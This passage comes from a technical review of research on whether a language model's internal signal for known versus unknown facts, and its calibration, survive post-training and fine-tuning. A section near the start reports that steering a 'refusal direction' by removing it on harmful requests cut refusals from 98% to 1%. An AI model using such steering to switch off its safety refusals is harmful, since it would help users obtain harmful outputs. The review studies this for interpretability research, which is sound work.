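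*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions more broadly. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in up to three versions: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished chat model.

They first looked at where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching one from a true statement about Paris. If the replacement pushed the model towards answering "true", that position carried relevant knowledge. The maps of these positions were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models. Hidden states from the base model also worked when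 inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

Next they looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones:

t = average hidden state for true statements − average hidden state for false statements

A probe built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the post-trained Llama models as a probe built from their own, with accuracy differing by at most four percentage points on each of six sets of statements. A large general shift in the scores would normally have reduced accuracy, which depends on which side of a cut-off each score falls. Adding the base model's direction to a post-trained model also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the model's own direction. Only one model in this test had supervised fine-tuning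 alone, because the researchers dropped the corresponding Mistral version after it performed no better than chance.

The direction for refusing harmful requests behaved differently. Du and colleagues extracted it from each version of Llama and used it to steer the finished chat model. They added it on harmless requests to cause refusals and removed it on harmful requests to prevent them.

| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
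|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
| The chat model itself | 100% | 1% |
| The supervised version | 98% | 36% |
| The base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, and it also worked poorly in Gemma 2 9B. The one exception was that adding it to the supervised version of Llama made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

The apparent conflict between this result and that of Ferrando and colleagues, who used directions from base models to control refusals in chat models, may arise because the two groups studied different things. Du and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, while the entity latents indicate whether a name is familiar, which is one possible reason to decline. Both results would follow if post-training leaves the detection of unfamiliar names largely in place but reworks how the model produces a refusal. That would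 favour a changed answering policy, because the response would be easier to retrain than the signal behind it. The argument assumes that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals of harmful requests work in similar ways, which neither group tested.

Du and colleagues also tried to explain why post-training changes a model's output confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which make all of a model's output probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Of the ten clearest examples in each model, between eight and ten were the same before and after post-training, with nearly the same properties, so these neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

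### Why fine-tuning on unknown facts is a harder test

These results show that an internal signal can survive further training, but ordinary chat training differs in important ways from fine-tuning on unknown facts. Du and colleagues checked statements from the supervised models' fine-tuning data, and the storage maps again barely changed. But their examples are facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, which the base model had almost certainly learned already. Their truth direction also differs from a known/unknown signal, because a model can classify "Paris is in China" as false without having any internal signal of whether it has learned where Michael Batkin was born.

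When chat training includes examples of declining unfamiliar questions, a signal for unfamiliar names helps the model reduce its loss, so training favors keeping it. Fine-tuning on unknown birthplaces removes this benefit. It could weaken the link between the "unknown" latent and refusal, which would change the answering policy, or make the latent itself less active on unfamiliar names, which would change internal confidence.

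Other researchers have come closer to this case by transferring probes across fine-tuning on a new domain, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked for latents that shift with the share of unknown facts in the training data. For the entity latents, the direct test would be to fine-tune a chat model on birthplaces it doesn't know, then count how often the original "unknown" latent is still active on new unfamiliar names. Steering alone could not show whether such names still activate the latent, because the model might decline to answer when researchers raise it artificially even if the names no longer do.

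## Probing the same model before and after fine-tuning

The most direct test so far of whether a known/unknown signal survives fine-tuning comes from Shi and colleagues, who probed one chat model and its own fine-tuned copy. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already declined some questions it could not answer, and fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require combining two facts. In one version they updated every weight. In the other they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains only a small correction:

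W_new = W + B · A

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W, so LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. The researchers then tested the models on FalseQA, in which some questions rest on a false premise. An invented example is "In which year did Napoleon first fly to Moscow?" The probes had to separate these unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

### Fresh probes and transferred probes

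Shi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer of the fine-tuned model, and every probe reached a high AUROC. They also fitted probes to the original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned one, where the AUROC stayed high. They report the same pattern after full fine-tuning. They plot the scores layer by layer but describe them in the text only as "high".

The first result is weaker than it looks, because a probe fitted after fine-tuning can pick up something that fine-tuning created. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The best probes for separating honest from dishonest conditions scored between 0.725 and 0.838 on the original models, and fine-tuning raised the scores by 0.162 to 0.275. High separability after fine-tuning therefore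 doesn't prove that the model had the same signal before. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, though. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that LoRA and similar methods can shift hidden states related to uncertainty without consistently making wrong answers easier to separate.

The transferred probes are better evidence because they can fail when fresh probes succeed. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) gives an example from a small Llama model trained on a series of classification tasks. Intervening at the start of a new task reduced the model's ability to name the earlier classes by 80 to 82 points. A probe fitted to the disrupted model's own hidden states still separated those classes nearly as well as in an undisturbed run, but a probe taken from the undisturbed run did not. The information was still there in a form the old probe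 could not use. In the model Shi and colleagues studied, the old probes did work, so fine-tuning had left the signal in roughly its old direction.

### What a preserved ranking leaves open

A transferred probe can have a high AUROC even if fine-tuning has shifted its scores. Suppose that in the original model, unknown questions average −2 and known questions average +2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the probe classifies everything above 0 as known. Now suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to every score.

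| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, unknown questions | −2 | +1 |
| Average score, known questions | +2 | +5 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unknown questions classified as known | 2% | 84% |
| Known questions classified as known | 98% | nearly 100% |

The probe ranks questions exactly as well after fine-tuning as before, with the same AUROC, but at the same threshold it now classifies most unknown questions as known. The average probability it assigns to unknown questions being known has risen from 0.12 to 0.73. By that measure, the model's internal confidence has changed.

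An uneven shift can also escape notice. If unknown questions rose by 3 and known ones by only 1, their averages would be +1 and +3, and the AUROC would be 0.92. Most people would still call that high, although the gap between the groups would have halved and 84% of the unknown questions would be on the wrong side of 0.

Whether such a shift affects the answer depends on how later layers use the signal. If they respond only when the signal passes a fixed level, as a sparse autoencoder's latents do, a shift could turn that response on or off for nearly every question. But fine-tuning also trains the later layers, which may adjust to the new level. Researchers would have to show both that the scores moved and that the answers changed with them.

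Fine-tuning on new facts can push many hidden states in the same direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derive this in a small model of factual memory, where each fact i has a key

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is a component shared by all keys, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state h_a of an old fact a at a rate of approximately

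dh_a/dt = −α · (average error gradient of the new facts)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so all the old states shift together and keep their relative positions. This happens only if the new facts pull in a consistent direction, for example because their answers all come from one part of the vocabulary. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of old facts no longer collapsed.

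They studied recall and did not measure a known/unknown signal. But their derivation applies to any name that shares the common component, including one the model has never seen, so held-out known and unknown questions could shift together. If part of that shift lay along the probe's direction, the results would resemble those in the table above. In their experiments, the shift shrank again once the model had learned the new facts, so a single measurement could depend on when researchers took it.

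Shi and colleagues had the measurements needed to check for a shift, because applying the original probes to the fine-tuned model produces a score for every question. The average score in each group and the share of unanswerable questions above the old threshold would show whether the scores shifted. Du and colleagues came closer to this check by reporting the accuracy of their transferred truth probe.

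### The fine-tuned model still declined selectively

Shi and colleagues measured honesty on five question sets using two metrics. The F1 score combines precision (the share of refusals that were justified) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions the model declined). The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the model still had a refusal gap of 23 points on FalseQA and 14 points on NEC, which asks about invented concepts. The gap was 50 points on KUQ and 51 points on SelfAware, which both contain many questions that nobody can answer. A model with no usable signal would decline both kinds of question equally often and have a gap of zero, so these refusals show, without any probe, that some signal survived and still influenced the answers. This model is therefore a milder case than Gekhman and colleagues'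 PaLM model, which answered everything.

### Recovery in sixty steps

Honesty recovered within 60 gradient steps, which is the second line of evidence that the answering policy changed. Shi and colleagues used refusal-aware instruction tuning, which trains a model on questions and pairs those it couldn't answer with refusals. They measured the recovery on FalseQA.

Other studies have found that models can retain abilities they no longer show in their behaviour. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a second task. Retraining on the first task then restored accuracy to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on how long the model had trained on the second.

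Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed the process more closely with an artificial grammar, in which each symbol can expand into several alternative pairs of lower-level symbols. They pretrained small transformers on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules (half the rules for each symbol in the main experiment). The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output. But when an omitted rule appeared in the input, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted the next token about as well as the grammar allowed. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more steps. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

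The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The number of steps before the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before the representation decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would double the first number and quadruple the second. This suggests that a probe that succeeds after brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate might fail after longer fine-tuning or at a higher rate. However, Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning introduced no new rules, and storing thousands of unknown facts could disturb the representations sooner.

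### Recovery or relearning?

Fast recovery is better evidence that stored facts survived fine-tuning than that refusal behaviour did. If a model regains one person's birthplace after retraining on other people's, it can't have learned the town from those examples. Refusing is a general behaviour, so a few dozen steps of "I don't know" training may teach it to a model that never had it.

The published figures suggest that much of the recovery on FalseQA was a general increase in refusals. After a full course of refusal training, the F1 score rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but the refusal gap fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If half the test questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything has an F1 score of 66.7. Shi and colleagues also tested mixing refusals into the original fine-tuning data, which produced a model that came close to declining everything. It scored 67.1, with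 a refusal gap of only 2.3 points.

On the same assumption, the F1 score and the refusal gap together determine the refusal rates. The fine-tuned model declined about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones before refusal training, and about 86% and 65% after it. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the model declines whenever a score passes a cut-off, the group means were about 0.6 standard deviations apart before refusal training and 0.7 after it. Refusal training therefore made the model much more likely to decline both kinds of question but barely improved its ability to tell them apart.

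This is equally compatible with a changed answering policy, which may only require moving the cut-off for refusal, and with a shift in the underlying scores. The recovery is also more selective on some other tests. On RefuNQ, a set of ordinary search questions altered so that some have no answer, the refusal gap rose from 17 to 32 points. It barely changed on KUQ and SelfAware, and fell from 14 to 9 on NEC.

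A simpler way to restore expression would be to show the model examples of suitable uncertainty in the prompt, without changing any weights. Shi and colleagues tried this on the HotpotQA model, and its F1 score fell on all five tests, including from 56.5 to 16.2 on FalseQA. They attribute the failure to fine-tuning, which they say damages the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. That may be right, but it means that prompting with examples was not enough to make the model express the surviving signal.

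Speed alone is a poor way to distinguish revival from new learning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that lost a skill in fine-tuning and were then trained on it again. A strongly relevant skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps, while training took about 3,000 steps if the model had only ever had a weakly relevant one. A threefold difference is hard to interpret without a comparison model, and Shi and colleagues' 60-step figure lacks one.

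To test whether fast recovery shows that the signal survived fine-tuning, researchers could run the same 60 steps of refusal training on a matched model that lacks the signal. They could make one by deleting the signal's direction from the weights, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their "unknown" latent, and checking with a fresh probe that nothing equivalent remains. If this model learned to decline as fast and as selectively as the fine-tuned one, fast recovery would not be evidence that the signal survived. A second control, with the same number of refusals assigned to questions at random, would show how much of the recovery comes from learning the form of a refusal.

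*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows how to build such controls into a relearning test. Its subject is a model whose mathematical reasoning collapsed after further instruction training, and it measures recovery after k updates as

R_k = (a_k − a_0) / (a_ref − a_0)

where a_0 is the accuracy of the broken model, a_k its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref the accuracy of a matching model that had kept its ability through the same instruction training. The researchers decided in advance that R_5 had to reach 0.75 before they would call the ability suppressed and restored, and they reached that conclusion. They also gave the retraining to the intact model, whose accuracy moved by at most 0.6 points, so the retraining was not adding skill of its own. A further control taught only the format of the answers. For honesty, the corresponding check would be to give 60 steps of refusal training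 to the original Llama model. If its refusals also rose sharply, part of the apparent recovery would be an effect of the training itself.

### Putting old weights back

Shi and colleagues built a repair method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, on the assumption that fine-tuning damages only a model's expression of uncertainty. The method finds the neurons that seem to matter most for honesty, restores their values from before fine-tuning, and then corrects for the mismatch with the rest of the network.

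The search begins with a score for each neuron, here meaning one row of a weight matrix:

s = average of (∂L/∂W)²

L is the model's loss on a set of examples, and W is the neuron's weights. A high score means that small changes to the neuron's weights strongly affect the loss. The squared gradients estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Shi and colleagues show that these gradients predict the expected damage from fine-tuning if the we changes are random, equally likely in all directions, and average to zero. Real fine-tuning pushes weights in consistent directions, so the score is better understood as a rule of thumb.

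They compute s once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples from the fine-tuning task, which makes 256 in total. Each neuron's priority is

r = s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task)

With natural logarithms, a neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 has a priority of 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is 0, because restoring that neuron would probably harm the task. The method takes the top half of the neurons in each layer, measures how far fine-tuning moved them relative to their original size, and keeps the 40% of layers with the largest movement. This selects 20% of the parameters.

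Simply returning these neurons to their old values creates a new problem, because the other neurons in the layer keep their fine-tuned values. The compensation step adjusts the restored weights so that, on the honesty examples X, the repaired layer's output comes closer to the original layer's output. It minimises

d = ‖W_repaired · X − W_original · X‖²

For each neuron k that keeps its fine-tuned value, the adjustment is

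c_k = (W_finetuned,k − W_original,k) / [H⁻¹]_kk · H⁻¹_:,k

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of d. The fraction measures how far neuron k has moved, and the column of H⁻¹ spreads a correction over the other weights according to how they interact with it.

The repair took about four minutes on the HotpotQA model. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%, compared with 27.05% after refusal training. Shi and colleagues say the method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty across four data sets and five model families. But on FalseQA, the repaired model resembled the refusal-trained one. Its F1 score was higher than the fine-tuned model's (68.3 against 56.5) and its refusal gap was smaller (17.6 points against 23.3).

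To test the parts of the method, they replaced the selected neurons with randomly chosen ones, left out the compensation, or did both. The table gives the HotpotQA model's averages over the five honesty tests.

| Version | F1 score | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 51.98 | 31.08 |
| Random neurons, no compensation | 54.21 | 23.04 |
| Random neurons with compensation | 65.44 | 36.31 |
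| Selected neurons, no compensation | 65.96 | 33.09 |
| Selected neurons with compensation | 72.84 | 42.64 |

Using random neurons with compensation yields 13.5 of the 20.9 points that the full method adds to the F1 score, or about 65%. For the model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the share is 64%. On the refusal gap, which increases only when refusal is selective, using random neurons yields about 45% of the full method's gain in the first model and 50% in the second.

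Without compensation, restoring the selected neurons gives an F1 score almost 12 points higher than restoring random ones. But the results don't support the claim that honest expression is localised in the selected neurons. A random fifth of the network would contain only about a fifth of them, yet restoring it with compensation still recovers much of the lost behaviour. The ability to decline is probably spread widely across the network, with some neurons contributing more than others.

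The repair also can't show that the fine-tuned model had kept its awareness. It copies weights from the original model and then makes the layers reproduce the original model's outputs on honesty examples. This could work equally well if fine-tuning had destroyed the signal, because the copied weights might restore it. The repair also selects neurons using the loss on honesty examples, which doesn't distinguish neurons that help recognise ignorance from those that help express it.

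### What the training facts and test questions leave out

Shi and colleagues did not sort the HotpotQA training questions by whether the original model could answer them. The fine-tuned model's accuracy of 30.65% suggests that the original model could not answer many of them, although some errors may come from failing to combine two known facts. The loss of honesty could therefore come from training on unknown facts, or from training on thousands of short answers that never include a refusal. To separate these causes, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of the model on known facts and another on unknown facts. If honesty fell equally in both copies, the unknown facts would not be the cause.

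The probe has a similar limitation, because FalseQA tests whether a model recognises a false premise, not a missing fact. Fine-tuning on new birthplaces could directly change how well a model recognises missing facts, but it may have very little effect on whether the model recognises that Napoleon could not have flown to Moscow.

Wording can also reveal that a question is unanswerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a classifier that used only weighted word frequencies on SelfAware and KUQ, two of the honesty tests in the Shi study. Trained on either set, it scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe could reach a similar score before and after fine-tuning by detecting vocabulary, and there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to disturb that signal. FalseQA may be harder to classify this way. Running a text-only classifier alongside the probes would show how much of their AUROC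 comes from wording.

### A rival result from training only on new facts

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, studied a case closer to the one in this report and reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on facts the models could not have known. Separate training sets described 20 invented contracts, 200 invented authors, and news events from after the models' training data ended.

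Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model replied that it had no information when asked whose death Farrell had announced that day. After full fine-tuning on the invented contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." The LoRA version answered "Ringo Starr's."

The researchers then asked 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport, and had people judge whether the replies properly admitted ignorance. After full fine-tuning on any of the three training sets, neither model ever did so. With LoRA, between zero and 15% of replies did. This loss of caution is far more complete than the one Shi and colleagues studied.

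Shen and colleagues recorded the Llama model's final-layer hidden states at the last token of each question. They reduced the states to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In the original model, the states for well-known facts were clearly separated from those for the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the states for the invented authors were indistinguishable from those for well-known facts, although the model had not been trained on the invented authors. LoRA reduced the separation similarly.

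The plots do not prove that unknown questions have come to look like known ones throughout the hidden state, which would mean that internal confidence has changed and the signal is gone. The plotted directions come from the variation among questions about non-existent things, and may not include the direction that best separates known from unknown questions. Two groups can overlap completely in such a plot even if a probe could easily separate them using the full hidden state.

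The choice of layer matters too. The final-layer state at the last token directly determines the first word of the reply. A model that used to begin with an apology and now begins with a name must have a different state there, even if earlier layers still distinguish the questions as before. Shen and colleagues give a formal version of this link:

|change in abstention| ≤ L_S · ‖W_U‖ · average‖h_after − h_before‖

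Here h is the final hidden state on unknown questions, W_U is the matrix that turns it into scores for the next token, and L_S bounds how quickly the abstention measure changes with those scores. By the inequality, abstention can fall a lot only if the final hidden states move a lot. But this holds whether fine-tuning altered the signal or only the policy that acts on it.

Their remedy gives a more specific hint that internal confidence changes. When they froze a random 80% of the weights during fine-tuning on the contracts, 81% of the Llama model's replies were still admissions of ignorance. This rose to 95% when they added a penalty that keeps the model close to its original predictions when an invented name replaces the subject of a training question. In these runs, the hidden states for the training questions moved far along a direction associated with abstention, while those for unseen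 questions barely moved. Admissions of ignorance therefore persisted when the hidden states for unseen questions stayed in place, as one would expect if a shift in those states causes the loss of abstention. However, the direction might represent the decision to decline rather than the model's lack of the fact.

The two studies also differ on how easily the damage can be repaired. When Shen and colleagues tried R-tuning, an earlier form of refusal training, at most about 2% of the Llama model's replies counted as admissions of ignorance. They counted only replies that clearly declined to answer, but by their description R-tuning adds an expression of uncertainty after an answer. Shi and colleagues trained their model to refuse directly, so the difference may come from the training format and the scoring rather than the models.

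### The study nobody has run

No study published by early December 2026 appears to sort facts into known and unknown, fine-tune a model on the unknown ones, and probe the same model on held-out questions before and after. Kaplan and colleagues sorted the facts and trained on the unknown ones, but they measured accuracy on held-out questions rather than probing the model. Shen and colleagues trained on facts that were certain to be unknown, but relied on plots instead of fitting a probe. Shi and colleagues fitted probes, but on a different kind of question.

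Probe results from before fine-tuning now exist for the model family that Shi and colleagues used. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) turned 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia into questions in both Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to each question from five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. Of the unknown facts, they kept only those that the model had missed all eight times for the probes.

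A linear probe on Llama's hidden states, taken just before the answer began, separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 0.953. The best layer was the 16th of 32. The same method scored 0.923 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.890 on a 31-billion-parameter one. Question length alone scored no more than 0.58, and topic popularity no more than 0.60.

These figures come from an easy version of the task, since the probes never had to deal with weakly known facts. The control probe at layer 0 scored about 0.5, but if layer 0 means the input embedding, this result doesn't show that the raw text is uninformative. The last token before the answer is part of the chat format and is identical for every question, so a probe at that position could not have scored any better. A classifier with access to the words of the question, like the small encoder that Seo and colleagues used,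 would be a fairer test.

To complete the experiment, researchers could fine-tune the same Llama model on some of the unknown facts, hold out the rest, and apply both the old probe and a newly trained one. They would have plenty of unknown facts to use, because 93% of the Arabic questions were unknown to the model. They would also need to record how often the model declined to answer before fine-tuning, because this rate differed by language. Llama declined 51.5% of the unknown questions in Arabic but only 5.0% of those in English, so it was already answering almost all of them in English.

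## Output confidence and calibration before and after fine-tuning

A model that no longer declines questions can still show uncertainty in the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Researchers can read those probabilities without fitting a probe, and several groups have compared them before and after fine-tuning. If Leo Gao's argument about imitation is right, a model's wording need not reflect these probabilities, so it could state without hedging that Michael Batkin was born in Leeds while assigning Leeds a probability of 3%.

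### Calibration error and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every bin. AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

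Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 known questions right and 10 of 100 unknown ones. If it reported 50% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be 0, because half of the 200 answers are right, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. The table shows a more useful model before fine-tuning and three ways fine-tuning might change it.

| | Confidence (known, unknown) | Accuracy (known, unknown) | ECE | AUROC for correctness |
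|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.90, 0.10 | 90%, 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Confidence rises everywhere | 0.99, 0.80 | 90%, 10% | 0.395 | 0.90 |
| Unknown questions catch up | 0.95, 0.95 | 90%, 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Known facts are lost | 0.90, 0.10 | 70%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.81 |

In the second row, confidence is 0.09 too high on half the questions and 0.70 too high on the other half, for an average of 0.395. The AUROC stays at 0.90 because every known question still has a higher score than every unknown one. It is below 1 only because the model answers a few known questions incorrectly and a few unknown ones correctly.

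The second row fits either a changed answering policy or a change in internal confidence that raises all scores together. The third row fits either a change in internal confidence that affects mainly unknown questions or a policy of sounding equally sure about everything. The last row fits damaged recall without a matching drop in confidence. If confidence also fell on the forgotten questions, the ECE could stay near 0.

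A simple model shows why output probabilities can't separate the first two hypotheses. Let s be the internal signal and c the output confidence, with

ln(c / (1 − c)) = a · s + b

Before fine-tuning, let a = 1 and b = 0, with s at 2.2 for known questions and −2.2 for unknown ones. This gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.10. Fine-tuning could leave s unchanged and change the later layers so that a = 0.73 and b = 2.99. Or it could leave a and b unchanged and move s to 4.6 and 1.4. Both changes produce confidences of 0.99 and 0.80. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure s itself, as Shi and colleagues tried to do by transferring probes.

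Fine-tuning can also improve calibration and discrimination together. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence. Both measures generally improved on new questions from the same domain, while accuracy hardly changed. The model may have learned to report a signal of uncertainty it already had, or learned which kinds of questions are hard.

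### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. They tested the models on MMLU and measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. They ran each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

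| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned, no template | ECE, instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose in every model, so the extra calibration error isn't a sign of lost knowledge. The researchers report no ranking measure, so it is unclear whether the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more confident overall. They calculated ECE over all four options instead of only the chosen one, so their figures are not directly comparable with most others.

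They then tested whether a model trusts an answer more when it appears as its own. They showed the instruction-tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the assistant's answers under all three ways of asking:

- 16 points higher, on average, when measured by the probability of the word "true"
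- 18 points higher when the model gave a percentage
- 27 points higher when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high"

GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so three quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and it would never have chosen many of them. The four confidences for one question should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between about 198% and 315% when the answers were attributed to the model, and between about 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user. Part of the gap may come from wording, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" for the model and "the answer" for the user.

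The model's weights and stored facts were identical in both conditions, so a large part of its stated confidence depends on how the conversation presents the answer. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a known/unknown signal. That signal may also have differed between the conditions, because changing the speaker changes the hidden states.

These results cover all of post-training, including training on human preferences. The training facts weren't sorted into known and unknown, so the study can't show whether unknown facts caused the miscalibration. Du and colleagues compared similar pairs of models and could not trace the change in output confidence to the neurons that make probabilities more or less extreme.

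### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

*Confident in a Confidence Score* studies supervised fine-tuning in isolation. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension questions from SQuAD and school math problems from GSM8K. They tracked 12 confidence scores, for a total of 216 combinations of model, task and score.

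The paper's "calibration" is closer to discrimination. Its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, tracks the quality of the remaining outputs as the least confident ones are discarded. A score of 1 means that ranking outputs by confidence works as well as ranking them by true quality, and 0 means it works no better than chance. The ratio fell in 112 combinations (43 of the falls were statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 of the rises were).

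Some of the models were not really performing the task before fine-tuning, so the researchers also measured the change from the end of the first epoch. After that epoch, the ratio fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the decreases were significant. Most of the clear changes therefore happened during the first epoch, while the models were still learning what kind of output the task required.

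Confidence levels changed more consistently than the ranking. From one epoch to the next, the average log-probability of the words in an output rose for 51% to 68% of test items, depending on the model and task. Quality often did not improve with it. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose in 53% of cases, but quality improved in only 8%. Some of the remaining answers were probably already right and could not improve, so the difference overstates the harm.

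A stricter count covers only outputs whose confidence rose while their quality fell, or the reverse, between the first epoch and the end of training. The researchers call the first group relatively overconfident and the second relatively underconfident. For Llama on SQuAD, 51% of outputs became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. Relative overconfidence was more common in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Flan-T5 was an exception on all three tasks, and 80% of its translation outputs became relatively underconfident.

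The researchers repeated the count with a consistency score, which measures how much the wording varies across several outputs generated with random parts of the network switched off. Confidence and quality usually moved in the same direction, but when they did not, underconfidence was the more common error in 14 of the 18 combinations. On translation, 54% of BART's outputs and 61% of Flan-T5's were underconfident. The same fine-tuned model can therefore look overconfident by one score and underconfident by another, which is evidence against a single internal quantity driving both scores.

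Fine-tuning can leave a model more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the correct one. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the scores became less useful for identifying correct answers in 35 of 72 cases.

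Similarity to the training data may explain part of the rise. In BART, confidence was slightly higher on reading questions and mathematics problems that resembled the training examples. Likewise, after training on thousands of questions about birthplaces, confidence could rise on a held-out question about an unknown person's birthplace because its form had become familiar. The study did not separate known facts from unknown ones, and the distinction barely applies to translation or mathematics.

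### Better error detection, inconsistent probes

*Small Updates, Big Doubts*, first released in February 2026, compares outputs with hidden states in the same fine-tuned models. The researchers used LoRA and two related methods to fine-tune three chat models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine) and SQuAD. They tested seven ways of detecting wrong answers from the outputs alone, and fitted separate linear probes to the models before and after fine-tuning.

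Accuracy rose by a few points at most. Detection improved much more, by up to 14 points of AUROC, for methods that use the probability of the answer or the agreement between repeated samples. Methods based on the spread of probability over individual words gave weaker or mixed results. The detectors followed the same pattern when the researchers updated all the weights, in one run for each model and data set.

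The table shows the AUROC of two measures for separating right answers from wrong ones, before and after LoRA. The first is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, and the second is the best linear probe.

| Data set | Model | Answer probability | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.698 → 0.762 | 0.753 → 0.722 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.719 → 0.782 | 0.760 → 0.727 |
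| NQ-Open | Mistral 7B | 0.679 → 0.789 | 0.775 → 0.728 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.815 → 0.866 | 0.809 → 0.864 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.813 → 0.897 | 0.856 → 0.865 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.757 → 0.869 | 0.867 → 0.868 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.668 → 0.744 | 0.736 → 0.741 |
| SQuAD | Mistral 7B | 0.703 → 0.725 | 0.781 → 0.745 |

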